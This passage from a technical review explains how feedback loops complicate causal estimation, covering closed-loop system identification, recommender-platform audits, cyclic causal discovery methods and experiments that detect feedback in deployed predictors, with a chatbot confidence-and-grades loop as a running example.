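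Sound engineers use a similar repair when a microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. *Identifiability Conditions for Acoustic Feedback Cancellation with the Two-Channel Adaptive Feedback Canceller* (2025) explains that a standard adaptive filter gives a biased estimate of the path from loudspeaker to microphone, because the loop makes the loudspeaker signal correlated with the incoming sound. Modelling the incoming sound together with the path can remove this bias under certain conditions.

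The indirect approach avoids the noise model by relating the output to *r* instead of *u*. In the original loop, with *K* = 2, each unit of *r* raises the temperature by 1/3. This response must equal *b*/(1 + 2*b*), so *b* is 1. The engineer has to record *r* and know the controller. Someone who believed that *K* was 2.5 would solve *b*/(1 + 2.5*b*) = 1/3 and get *b* = 2, so a 25% error about the thermostat would double the estimate. Such errors can arise even when the engineer knows the controller's design. For example, a heater already at full power cannot respond to a further fall in temperature, and Enqvist lists this kind of saturation among the causes of inaccurate estimates.

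Joint input-output methods treat the input and the output as two results of the same external variation. Each unit of *r* raises the heating by 1/3 and the temperature by 1/3, so the ratio of the two responses gives *b* = 1. This is the same as the instrument calculation. The engineer doesn't need to know *K* but does need a record of *r*, though some joint methods do without one. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) applies this calculation to precision machines as an "indirect approach" and finds that it removes the significant bias of the direct estimate. In a two-stage version, the engineer first estimates the part of the input that *r* explains and then relates the output to that part alone.

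### The cost of estimating inside a loop

The indirect and joint methods usually give less precise estimates than a direct method with a correct noise model. In the worked loop, the standard error of the instrument estimate is about 3/√(*n*Var(*r*)) for *n* observations, whereas it would be 1/√(*n*Var(*r*)) without the thermostat. With 100 observations and Var(*r*) = 1, these are 0.3 and 0.1. The thermostat cancels two-thirds of every deliberate change in the heating, so the engineer needs nine times as many observations for the same precision.

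Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, find the same pattern in systems that respond over time. Estimates are poor at the frequencies where the controller works well. They also warn that the estimates may have infinite variance in a finite sample, even if they converge to the right answer as data accumulate, because they are ratios and noise can bring the denominator close to zero. A geometric average of the estimates from two or more experiments generally has finite variance.

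Still, feedback does not always make an experiment less informative. Gustavsson and colleagues argue that comparing experiments with the same excitation is often unfair, because the practical limit is usually on how much the output may vary. Suppose the room's occupants will tolerate a temperature variance of 2. Without the thermostat, the weather already accounts for 1, so *r* can have variance 1. The thermostat reduces the weather's effect on the temperature, which leaves more room for deliberate variation. The temperature's variance is then (Var(*r*) + 1)/9, so *r* can have variance 17, and the error variance of the estimate is 9/17, or 53%, of what it would be without feedback.

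For a simple dynamic system with a limit on output variance, Gustavsson and colleagues found that the experiments that gave the most accurate estimates included feedback. Except in a degenerate case, no input chosen without feedback could match them. Their rule of thumb is to control the output as tightly as possible and then add random variation until the output reaches the variance limit.

### When nobody can add outside variation

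Deliberate variation has practical costs. Shardt, a control engineer, notes that it can make a process needlessly variable and worry its operators. Without it, a delay alone may not be enough. Suppose that the room also retains some of its own warmth:

*y*(*t*) = 0.9*y*(*t* − 1) + 0.2*u*(*t* − 1) + noise
*u*(*t*) = −2*y*(*t*)

Substituting the thermostat's rule gives *y*(*t*) = 0.5*y*(*t* − 1) + noise. A room that retains only half of its warmth, with a heater that does nothing, would produce the same log, as would infinitely many other combinations of room and heater. Gustavsson and colleagues use a loop of this form to show that knowing the controller's strength does not help. Switching methods does not help either, because the indirect approach has the same identifiability conditions as the direct one (Pelckmans, 2010).

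Changing the controller does help. If the thermostat runs part of the time with *K* = 1, the temperature's persistence is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 under *K* = 2. Lowering *K* by 1 raised the persistence by 0.2, so each unit of heating raises the temperature by 0.2. Without external excitation, two suitably different controllers are enough for a system with one input and one output. A system with several inputs needs at least 1 + (inputs ÷ outputs) controllers, so three inputs and one output require four. This result of Gustavsson and colleagues assumes that the system itself stays the same and that there is a delay somewhere in the loop.

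A single controller can also suffice if it is complex enough. Suppose that the thermostat uses the last two readings, *u*(*t*) = −2*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1). The temperature then follows

*y*(*t*) = 0.5*y*(*t* − 1) − 0.2*y*(*t* − 2) + noise

If the room itself has only a one-hour memory, the two-hour term must have come through the heating, which gives an effect of 0.2. As with the quadratic delivery forecast, the log cannot confirm the one-hour assumption. Walls that store heat for two hours could produce the same term, as Gustavsson and colleagues show.

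Controller complexity and external excitation can partly replace each other. In *Identification and the information matrix*, Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues derive the exact trade-off for common linear models with a delay in the loop. They calculate how varied the external signal must be when the controller is too simple for noise alone to make the data informative.

### A digital platform as a controller

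A platform that adjusts its recommendations to what people watch works much like a thermostat. An outside auditor usually cannot randomise the recommendations or change the algorithm. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask when such an auditor could still measure the recommendations' effect on viewing. Their model has two equations, given here with a time step of one week:

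next week's viewing = effect of this week's viewing + effect of this week's recommendations + shock
this week's recommendations = response to this week's viewing + carry-over from last week's recommendations

The recommendations may be completely deterministic, because the auditor gets variation from shocks to viewing, such as unexpected news or new trends. Suppose a site recommends one video for each hour a user watched this week, plus half as many videos as it recommended last week. Two groups of users each watched 10 hours this week. Last week one group received 8 recommendations and the other received 4, so this week they receive 14 and 12. If the first group watches an hour more on average next week, the two extra recommendations added that hour, or half an hour each.

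The comparison depends on shocks in two consecutive weeks. One made last week's recommendations differ, and the other brought the two groups to the same viewing this week. If only one of those weeks had a shock, everyone with the same viewing could have received the same recommendations, leaving no overlap. Cheng and colleagues prove that two such shocks are enough if the platform is responsive, meaning roughly that changes in viewing can push the recommendations to any level. With fewer shocks, in some systems no auditor could recover the effect from the same records. If all the relationships are linear, one shock can suffice, provided the auditor observes the users for longer and the platform's responses are varied enough.

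The method replaces randomisation with assumptions about memory and shocks. It assumes that older events affect next week's viewing only through this week's viewing and recommendations. Shocks must also be independent from week to week and able to produce any level of viewing. A news story that holds people's attention for a month breaks the independence assumption. It may lead the platform to recommend more videos and also keep people watching, so the auditor would attribute some of the story's effect to the recommendations. Anything else that influences both recommendations and viewing must be recorded. Cheng and colleagues argue that the one-step memory assumption is reasonable for platforms that constantly retrain on fresh data. They also argue that it can be useful even when slightly wrong, because adjusting for a long history makes overlap much harder to achieve.

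Their main experiment tested this trade-off in a simulation with 2,000 users, 1,000 items and four topics. A user's rating of an item rose by one point if any of the last three recommendations had been on the same topic. The researchers estimated one user's average rating after a recommendation on a particular topic. With 751 time steps, a recommender that kept learning and adjustment for only the latest rating, they report an estimate of 4.74 in the text and 4.68 in a table, compared with a benchmark of 4.76 calculated from the simulation's rules. Adjusting for three ratings would have matched the user's real memory, but 4 of the 27 combinations of past ratings then had no observations for that topic. This left the estimate undefined, so the shorter history worked better in this simulation. However, the test covered only one simulated user, and the estimate was less accurate for a recommender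 that had stopped learning.

Another simulation violated the assumption to increasing degrees. With 256 records, when older influences were no stronger than recent ones, the estimator that ignored older history had the smaller error with about 8 or more variables. When older influences were at least ten times as strong, it had the smaller error only with about 77 or more.

Cheng and colleagues also studied the economists' original problem, using avocado prices and sales in two US regions from 2015 to 2018. After adjusting for sales in one earlier period, they estimated that demand was about 15% lower at high prices than at low ones. When they adjusted for nine periods, half of the observed sales histories had no high-price cases for comparison. These data show how quickly overlap disappears, but they can't confirm the 15% estimate because nobody knows the true effect. For instance, a holiday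 that sellers foresee could raise both prices and demand without appearing in earlier sales.

### Nonlinear systems

Most of the results from control engineering assume linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. Neural networks can represent far more complicated behaviour, but they don't remove the correlation between input and noise. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difficulty with direct methods. Some systems, such as certain drones, are stable only while a controller is running. If engineers train a model by simulating such a system without its controller, the model's predictions can grow without limit.

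Their method extends the indirect approach. The model contains an exact copy of the known controller and a neural network that represents a stable response. In the heated room, the network would learn the response of temperature to *r*, which is 1/3, and the copy of the controller would convert this into the effect of heating, which is 1. Every model built this way is stable under the controller if the controller itself is suitably stable. The design can also represent every system that the controller stabilises. In the 2025 experiments, the method was more accurate than direct methods.

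*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to families of related systems, such as a robot carrying different loads. In the paper's experiments, the extended method learned unstable systems on which methods without the stability guarantee diverged. It also outperformed direct methods when external excitation was weak, and worked in environments absent from the training data.

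The proof that the estimates converge to the truth covers only linear systems. In a linear loop, the noise that passes through the controller can be separated exactly from the response to *r*. In a nonlinear loop, the size of that response may depend on the noise, and Boroujeni and colleagues separate the two only approximately. The engineer must also know the controller well enough to copy it, which is hard if the controller includes people who decide when to intervene.

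## Can a causal graph that contains loops be learned from data?

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which arrows a causal graph contains. The engineer in the heated room already knew the arrows in the loop and only had to estimate their strength, but assessors are often unsure which arrows exist. Suppose a company records two averages for each topic its chatbot handles: how confident the answers sound, *X*, and the grade raters give them, *Y*, both relative to their usual levels. Topics with more confident answers have higher grades. Raters may reward confidence, an automatic tuning process may make the chatbot more confident where it scores well, or both.

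A cyclic causal model allows a variable to affect itself through other variables. In the linear version, each variable equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

**X** = *B* **X** + noise

Here **X** is the list of all variables and *B* is a matrix of direct effects, with a zero wherever the graph has no arrow. For the chatbot, the model is

*X* = *aY* + *e*₁
*Y* = *bX* + *e*₂

where *b* is the effect of confidence on grades and *a* the effect of grades on confidence. Substituting each equation into the other gives

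*X* = (*e*₁ + *ae*₂)/(1 − *ab*)
*Y* = (*be*₁ + *e*₂)/(1 − *ab*)

This is the only solution unless *ab* = 1. In that case, substitution gives *X* = *X* + *e*₁ + *ae*₂, which has a solution only if *e*₁ + *ae*₂ = 0. For any number of variables, the model has a unique solution when *I* − *B* is invertible, where *I* is the identity matrix.

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) warn in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that an intervention can leave a system that had a solution without one. Suppose that *a* and *b* both equal 1, but a filter lowers confidence by half a unit for every unit of confidence it detects. The filter offsets half of the feedback, so the system has a unique solution. Switching the filter off leaves a loop with *ab* = 1, and confidence would drift without settling.

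The equations describe a loop that has settled. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, explains that the noise must stay fixed for each case while the variables adjust to each other. Each full round multiplies the remaining distance from equilibrium by *ab*, so the loop settles if *ab* lies between −1 and 1. If new noise arrived at every step, the same coefficients would produce different data. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and equal noise variances, the correlation between confidence and grades is 0.75 in the settled loop. If each variable responds to the other's previous value and new noise arrives at every step, their correlation within a step is zero.

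### What two variables can reveal

Suppose that the settled loop has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, and that both noise terms are independent and Gaussian (normally distributed) with variance 1. Apart from the averages, Gaussian data contain only three facts about two variables: the two variances, here 1.95 and 1.81, and the covariance, 1.41. The model has four unknowns, namely *a*, *b* and the two noise variances. Infinitely many combinations therefore fit, including these:

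| Effect of grades on confidence, *a* | Effect of confidence on grades, *b* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.78 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.74 |

All four are stable, so requiring the loop to settle does not rule any of them out. The data do not even determine whether confidence raises or lowers grades.

Non-Gaussian noise provides more information about the causal structure than Gaussian noise does. Suppose that each noise term is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that an analyst fits the one-way model with *b* = 0.72. The residual, *Y* − 0.72*X*, has zero correlation with *X*, but its size depends on *X*. It is 0.4 when *X* is ±1.875 and 1.2 when *X* is ±0.625. The one-way model requires noise that is independent of *X*, so that model is wrong. If the noise were Gaussian, zero correlation would imply independence, and the residual's size would not depend on *X*.

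*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues, 2012) turns this idea into a general method. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for combinations of the recorded variables that are fully independent of each other. If the noise terms are independent and at most one is Gaussian, ICA recovers them, but not their order or scale, so the analyst still has to decide which noise term belongs to which variable.

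For the chatbot, two answers remain. Each equation can be solved for the other variable, which gives

*X* = (1/*b*)*Y* − *e*₂/*b*
*Y* = (1/*a*)*X* − *e*₁/*a*

These equations have the same form as the originals, and their noise terms are independent, so (1/*b*, 1/*a*) fits exactly as well as (*a*, *b*). In the example, the candidates are (0.5, 0.4), with a loop product of 0.2, and (2.5, 2), with a loop product of 5. A loop with a product of 5 would magnify every disturbance fivefold each round, so an assessor who knows that the system settles can choose (0.5, 0.4).

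This choice assumes that neither variable affects itself directly. Suppose confidence grows by 10% per round on its own, each unit of grade lowers it by 0.25, and each unit of confidence raises the grade by 2. This system also settles, and with suitable noise its equilibrium data exactly match those of the (0.5, 0.4) loop. Lacerda and colleagues acknowledge that equilibrium data cannot determine such self-effects. They also show that stability guarantees a single candidate if no two loops share a variable, but that overlapping loops can leave several.

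An intervention needs neither non-Gaussian noise nor the stability argument. If developers hold confidence at *x*, the rule that made it depend on grades no longer operates, and what remains is

*Y* = *bx* + *e*₂

In the experiment, raising *x* by one unit raises the average grade by *b*, or 0.4, whereas the ordinary regression slope is 0.72. Because the experiment breaks the loop, it can't be used to estimate *a*. It also doesn't directly measure the effect of a small push while the loop keeps running. Adding one unit to *e*₁ would eventually raise confidence by 1.25 and grades by 0.5, because confidence and grades raise each other.

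### Loops and conditional independence

Many discovery methods ignore the shape of the noise and test only which variables are independent of each other, given the values of others. These tests can't distinguish the arrows between confidence and grades alone, because the two are dependent whichever way the influence runs. Other variables can help. Let *A* be a setting that affects only the chatbot's confidence, and let *B* now stand for the raters' experience, which affects only grades:

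*A* → *X* ⇄ *Y* ← *B*

*A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs* (Richardson, 2013) uses this structure to illustrate an algorithm that finds the features shared by every graph consistent with a set of independences. Graphs are linked to independences by d-separation, which treats two variables as independent if every path between them is blocked. Conditioning on a variable that passes influence along a path blocks that path, while conditioning on a common effect of two variables opens a path between them.

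In this graph *A* and *B* are independent, both unconditionally and given *X* and *Y* together. No other independences hold. Only two graphs have this pattern, and both contain a loop between *X* and *Y*. In one, *A* enters the loop at *X* and *B* at *Y*, and in the other these are swapped. The algorithm therefore detects the loop but can't determine where *A* and *B* enter it.

The result requires no hidden variables and that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure. The second condition, called faithfulness, can fail in a balancing loop. If confidence raises grades by 0.4 per unit, grades lower confidence by 0.4 per unit and the noise variances are equal, the two effects cancel and the correlation is zero. With Gaussian noise, confidence and grades would then test as independent.

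Linear simultaneous-equation models obey d-separation even with loops, a result that *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Deciding Markov Equivalence of Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2013) credits to Peter Spirtes. Nonlinear models may not. Suppose that *A* determines how strongly grades affect confidence and *B* how strongly confidence affects grades:

*X* = *AY* + *e*₁
*Y* = *BX* + *e*₂

Let *A* and *B* be independent, each equal to 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, and let the noise be Gaussian. When both effects are 0.8, the loop amplifies the noise, so fewer topics have confidence and grades both very close to their usual levels. The share that do is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 times what it would otherwise be. Among all topics near those levels, *A* is 0.8 in half of the cases with *B* = 0, but in only 26% of those with *B* = 0.8. *A* and *B* are therefore dependent given *X* and *Y*, contrary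 to d-separation.

Under sigma-separation, which corrects the rule, conditioning on a variable that passes influence along a path blocks the path only if one of the variable's arrows on that path leads out of its loop. Conditioning on *X* does not block *A* → *X* → *Y* ← *B*, because *X* and *Y* are on a common loop. *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2017) proves that an analyst can apply the new rule by running ordinary d-separation on a suitably modified graph. Hiding some variables does not change the rule's results for the rest.

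Sigma-separation is the safer rule, but it is less informative. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, show that it never implies a false independence but can miss a true one, under conditions that include unique solutions within each loop. In the linear model, it misses the independence of *A* and *B* given *X* and *Y*. For the four-variable graph, it implies only that *A* and *B* are unconditionally independent. The same is true of a graph without loops in which *A* and *B* each affect both *X* and *Y*, and *X* affects *Y*. An analyst who allows for nonlinear effects therefore can't detect this loop from independences alone.

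### Recovering blocks instead of loops

Lacerda and colleagues illustrate the limits of ICA with five variables:

*X*₁ → *X*₂ → *X*₃ → *X*₄ → *X*₂
*X*₂ → *X*₅

The coefficients around the loop are 2, −1 and −0.3, and their product is 0.6. A second model, with the loop reversed and a product of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, gives the same distribution. In the reversed model, *X*₁ directly affects *X*₄ instead of *X*₂, but in both models *X*₁ affects the loop and the loop affects *X*₅.

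Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, prove that this agreement is general. They merge all variables that lie on common loops into single blocks and keep the arrows between blocks. The resulting graph, the condensation, has no loops of its own. Here it is

{*X*₁} → {*X*₂, *X*₃, *X*₄} → {*X*₅}

All linear models that fit the same distribution have the same condensation, the graph formed by merging each group of variables that affect one another through loops into a single node, if the noise terms are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and no common causes are hidden. This holds even if the loops overlap or are unstable.

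The proof concerns how equations can be matched to variables. An equation can be matched to any variable that appears in it, but each variable needs exactly one equation. If *X*₂'s equation is reassigned to *X*₄, then *X*₄'s must go to *X*₃, and *X*₃'s to *X*₂. Such a chain of reassignments must return to the variable where it started, which is possible only if the variables form a loop in the graph. Reassigning equations can therefore rearrange arrows within a block but cannot move a variable out of it.

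This greatly reduces the computation. The original ICA method may have to consider every matching, and there can be up to 3.6 million matchings for ten variables. Madaleno and colleagues find one valid matching, discard coefficients below a chosen threshold, and merge the loops in the resulting graph. The computation after ICA grows at most with the cube of the number of variables.

Madaleno and colleagues ran simulations with ten variables, between 50 and 100,000 observations, and both stable and unstable loops. With more data, the recovered blocks and the arrows between them approached the correct answer for both kinds of loop, but the individual arrows did so only for stable loops. In small samples, a threshold that is too high can split a loop, and one that is too low can let a false arrow merge separate blocks. The simulated data met the method's assumptions, and the team knows of no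 real data set with loops whose detailed causal graph researchers agree on.

A condensation supports predictions about interventions on whole blocks. Setting *X*₂, *X*₃ and *X*₄ together has the same effect on *X*₅ in both of the five-variable models. But if only *X*₃ is set, an extra unit raises *X*₅ by 0.9 in one model and by 1.5 in the other. For the chatbot, the condensation is a single block containing confidence and grades. The company could learn from it that the two affect each other, which is useful if nobody knew about the tuning process, but not how much confidence inflates the grades.

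### How much data the blocks require

Oh, Han and Park (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, derive a lower limit on the number of observations that any method needs to recover the whole condensation. The limit is proportional to

*s* log(*ep*/*s*) + *d* log(*ep*/*d*)

where *p* is the number of variables, *s* the size of the largest block, *d* the largest number of outside variables that directly affect any one block, and *e* about 2.718. If the sample is too small, every method has a substantial chance of error on at least one model in the class. The first term is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose *s* variables out of *p*, and reflects the work of finding out which variables belong together. The second reflects the search for a block's outside causes.

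With 50 variables, blocks of at most two and one outside cause, the expression equals about 13. With 5,000 variables it equals about 27, so a hundredfold increase in variables only roughly doubles the limit. Keeping 50 variables but allowing blocks of up to ten raises it to about 31. The expression leaves out a constant, so these figures are useful for comparison but are not sample sizes.

Learning a loop can require far more data when the feedback is weak. Oh and colleagues show that as the effects in a two-variable loop shrink, the data become indistinguishable from those of two unconnected variables, although the correct blocks remain different. If *a* and *b* were both 0.01, the correlation between confidence and grades would be about 0.02. With 10,000 topics, that is only two standard errors from zero, and detecting a correlation is easier than showing that it comes from a loop.

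The BlockExo algorithm starts by looking for a block of variables that no others affect. It takes a candidate set, regresses the other variables on it, and tests whether the residuals are independent of the candidate set. They are independent only if no arrows enter the set from outside. In the chatbot's loop, confidence alone fails because the residual *Y* − 0.72*X* still depends on *X*. Grades alone also fail, so the smallest set that passes contains both. If confidence affected grades but grades did not affect confidence, confidence alone would pass.

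After finding a block, the algorithm searches for the next one among the remaining variables. It adjusts for as few already placed variables as possible, and the smallest adequate set is the new block's direct outside causes. The method does not need faithfulness, so it still works when a balancing loop produces zero correlation. It requires every subset of the equations to have a unique solution when the other variables are held fixed.

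Under further conditions, including that the dependences it must detect are strong enough, the amount of data BlockExo needs grows with *p*, *s* and *d* in the same way as the lower limit. In simulations with 50 variables, non-overlapping loops and at most one outside cause per block, BlockExo recovered the entire condensation in all 20 trials with 384 observations, while the method of Madaleno and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.2, did so in 12 trials. With overlapping loops and up to two outside causes, both methods succeeded in all 20 trials with 768 observations. BlockExo was slower, and the number of sets it may have to check grows quickly with block size.

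### Signs of effects in systems that never settle

All of these ICA-based results assume that each case's noise stays fixed while the loop settles. Van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar (2026), in *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, study systems continuously disturbed by new Gaussian noise. The variables keep moving, but their overall distribution stays the same. The analyst knows the graph but has only unordered snapshots of the system.

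Snapshots can't show how fast the system runs. If every effect were twice as strong and the noise variance twice as large, the system would run twice as fast, but the snapshots would look the same. Van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar therefore ask only whether each arrow in the graph represents a positive or negative effect. The sign can always be determined from the covariance matrix for some arrows, never for others, and only with certain data for the rest.

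Covariances determine an arrow's sign if removing the arrow would make two dependent variables independent, a condition we can check from the graph alone. For example, if the only arrow runs from confidence to grades, removing it would make them independent, so the sign of their covariance is the sign of the effect. If arrows run both ways, confidence and grades remain dependent when either arrow is removed. Their covariance is then consistent with a positive, zero or negative effect in either direction, so snapshots of these two variables alone are not enough to determine either sign.

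A recorded common cause can lead to the intermediate case. Suppose that difficult topics lower both confidence and grades, and that confidence may also affect grades. Difficulty alone would make confidence and grades rise and fall together, so if their covariance is negative, confidence must lower grades. If the covariance is positive, it may remain unclear whether confidence raises or lowers grades. The covariances determined the sign of this effect in 44% of 1,000 simulated systems with this structure. For two other structures, the figures were 64% and 85%. These percentages depend on how the coefficients were sampled, so they don't predict how often the method would work in practice.

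### Hidden common causes and unknown measurements

The assumption of independent noise is mainly an assumption that nothing important is missing. If topic difficulty affects both confidence and grades and nobody records it, it enters both noise terms and makes them dependent. The consequences can be severe. In the loop with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, the solution is

*X* = 1.25*e*₁ + 0.625*e*₂
*Y* = 0.5*e*₁ + 1.25*e*₂

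Two hidden influences that affect both variables with these weights would produce the same data without any arrow between confidence and grades. In that case, setting confidence to a higher level would leave grades unchanged. Neither more data nor non-Gaussian noise could distinguish this graph from the one with a loop, because both produce the same distribution.

When some variables are hidden, learning the graph therefore requires either other restrictions or a less specific answer. Ni describes work by Dai and colleagues that allows both loops and hidden variables in linear non-Gaussian models, but recovers only a class of graphs that could all have produced the data. Jin and colleagues recover a single model by assuming that the hidden causes are Gaussian, that the other noise is not, and that the loops are stable and do not overlap. They also restrict how the hidden causes act. Madaleno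 and colleagues leave open whether their result about condensations holds when there are hidden common causes. In the continuously disturbed systems, the sign of confidence's effect on grades can't be identified if topic difficulty is hidden. With a suitable instrument, such as a setting that affects only confidence, the sign can still be identified, even inside a loop.

Measurement can also hide the loop. A company might measure confidence with a classifier that also responds to the quality of an answer, so each recorded score mixes several underlying variables. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that when both the mixture and the arrows are unknown, passive data from a stable linear system with two or more variables leave the effects in *B* completely undetermined, because any other stable set of effects would produce the same scores under some mixture. Non-Gaussian noise does not remove this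 ambiguity. Under their conditions, interventions that change how individual variables respond to the others can remove it, but the experimenter generally must target every variable. One can be left out only if it directly affects all the others.

Hidden common causes are less of a problem if they behave the same way across several periods. Suppose that for one month testers give the chatbot more varied instructions, which raises the variance of *e*₁ by 1 and changes nothing else. The variance of confidence rises by 1.56 and its covariance with grades by 0.625. The ratio of the two increases is 0.4, the effect of confidence on grades. Topic difficulty contributes equally to both periods, so it cancels out. BACKSHIFT, a method that Ni reviews, extends this calculation to cases where nobody knows which variables received the extra variation, but it requires several periods with sufficiently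 different patterns of variation, and hidden causes that stay the same. If the variance of topic difficulty also rose by 1 that month, and each unit of difficulty directly lowered both confidence and grades by one unit, the ratio would be 0.77.

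## Which experiments detect feedback, and how much data do they need?

The chatbot's testers varied its instructions for a month to learn how confidence affects grades. A much smaller change can reveal feedback if it is chosen at random for each case. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) develops such a method for systems whose predictions may influence their own future inputs.

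*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) illustrates the problem with a classifier that scores search queries for commercial intent. One of its inputs is the expected cost of a click on an advert. If another team begins to fetch more adverts for queries with high scores, more adverts compete for those queries, click prices rise, and the next scores are higher still. The classifier's developers may not know that anyone uses the scores this way. If they knew every way the scores affect the classifier's inputs, they could switch each one off in a small experiment, but they are unlikely to have a complete list in a company where many predictors feed into one another.

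### Adding noise to published predictions

The noise method has three steps:

1. Calculate this week's score for each query and draw a small random number that is independent of everything else.
2. Publish only the sum of the two, and record both parts.
3. Calculate next week's scores and regress them on this week's random numbers.

The slope of the regression measures the feedback. A slope of 0.2 means that raising a published score by one unit raises the next score by 0.2. The random numbers can affect next week's scores only through what people or programs do with the published ones, so the developers don't need to know which channel the feedback takes. They could use the same regression for an assessment signal, with a later grade or outcome in place of the next score.

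The correlation between successive scores doesn't distinguish feedback from natural carryover. Suppose that there is no feedback, and that 80% of a query's score carries over to the next week because commercial queries tend to stay commercial. Regressing next week's score on this week's gives 0.8. It also gives 0.8 if only 60% carries over naturally and feedback adds 0.2. Regressing next week's score on the noise instead gives 0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

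Wager and colleagues show that, for a large number of independent cases, *n*, the standard error of the slope is

natural standard deviation / (noise standard deviation × √*n*)

where the natural standard deviation is that of the next scores without added noise. If it is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 100,000 cases, the standard error is 1/(0.1 × 316), or about 0.03. A slope of 0.2 would be easy to detect, but a slope of 0.05 could easily be missed. Halving the standard error takes either twice as much noise or four times as many cases.

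Developers can also gain precision by predicting next week's score from this week's and relating only the remaining variation to the noise. In the example, this week's score explains 64% of the variance in next week's. The remaining standard deviation is 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 0.019. Without this adjustment, the same precision would require 2.8 times as many cases.

If the strength of feedback depends on the score, Wager and colleagues use the noise to estimate the slope of the feedback at each score level, then combine these slopes into a curve. They assume that feedback depends only on the published score and adds to what the next score would have been without it. Even under these assumptions, the method cannot detect feedback that raises every score by the same amount, because such feedback does not vary with the noise. It also misses feedback from anyone who can see the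 original scores, so Chamandy and colleagues give other teams only the noisy ones.

Wager and colleagues ran their pilot study with a classifier from a working search engine, but they simulated the feedback in historical data. They fit the classifier on half of about 100,000 records and used the other half for the simulation. Over five simulated periods, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while half a dozen invented rules raised certain inputs after positive predictions. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, although the rules violated its assumption that feedback is additive. The pilot tested the estimator on realistic data but did not show whether the search engine itself had feedback.

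Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the average squared error of the published predictions. Correcting for feedback may require more noise than detecting it. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions, estimating and subtracting the feedback each week. Noise of 0.1 left the early predictions about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, noise of 0.7 worked well, and noise of 1.3 did more harm than good.

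### Assigning predictions at random

The randomised test in *Actions Have Consequences* applies to outcomes with two possible values. Researchers give each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by the equivalent of a coin toss. They then use a chi-squared test to check whether the outcome rates in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% significance level, the paper's formula for the number of cases in each group is

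*N* = 3.84 × [2(*r*₀ + *r*₁) − (*r*₀ + *r*₁)²] / [2(*r*₀ − *r*₁)²]

where *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions. If the rates are 10% and 12%, the fraction is 0.3916/0.0008 = 489.5, and *N* is about 1,880.

An experiment of that size has about 50% power, meaning it would miss the effect about half the time. The paper's formula sets the chi-squared statistic equal to 3.84, the threshold for significance, when results exactly match their expected values. Real results vary around those values, so the statistic falls below 3.84 about as often as above it. The usual target of 80% power requires about 3,840 cases per group.

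| Outcome rates | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 98 | 200 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,220 | 14,750 |
| 50% and 52% | 4,800 | 9,810 |

The paper uses "region of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with a given number of cases. With 1,000 cases per group and a rate of 10% under one prediction, the formula puts the edge of this region at a difference of about 2.8 percentage points. But the test still misses a difference of that size half the time. For 80% power, the difference would have to be about 4.1 points.

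The test assumes that predictions affect all kinds of cases equally. Suppose a warning raises the outcome rate by 10 points for half of the cases and lowers it by 10 points for the other half. The overall rate would be the same with or without the warning, so the test would probably find no feedback. A negative result therefore does not rule out feedback, although a positive result is still evidence of it. Researchers could test each kind of case separately, but each test would need a large enough sample.

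In simulations based on six public datasets, the test found large effects with few cases but often missed small effects. In one set of simulations, only wrong predictions could change the outcome, as when a patient whom treatment could save receives palliative care instead. Random assignment produces many wrong predictions, which makes this kind of feedback easier to detect but could kill patients in a real hospital. The test worked more consistently than a method that monitors a deployed model's true positive rate, the share of positive cases it identifies, partly because an accurate model makes few errors and so causes little of this feedback. The researchers had to reconstruct that other method from its published description.

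The paper's only test on real outcomes used the Open Bandits dataset, from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The site had placed some recommended items at random, so the researchers treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's data (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. The women's result doesn't rule out an effect. Position on a page is not a prediction, so the case study mainly shows how much data the test needs when effects are small and outcomes are rare.

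When the researchers discarded enough non-clicks to make half of the remaining records clicks, the detection rate for men in samples of 1,000 rose from 5% to 23%. Balancing the data this way reduces the number of records needed to detect feedback. But the site still had to show items to a very large number of people to collect those clicks, so balancing reduces the size of the experiment by much less.

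### Predictions that change which cases arrive

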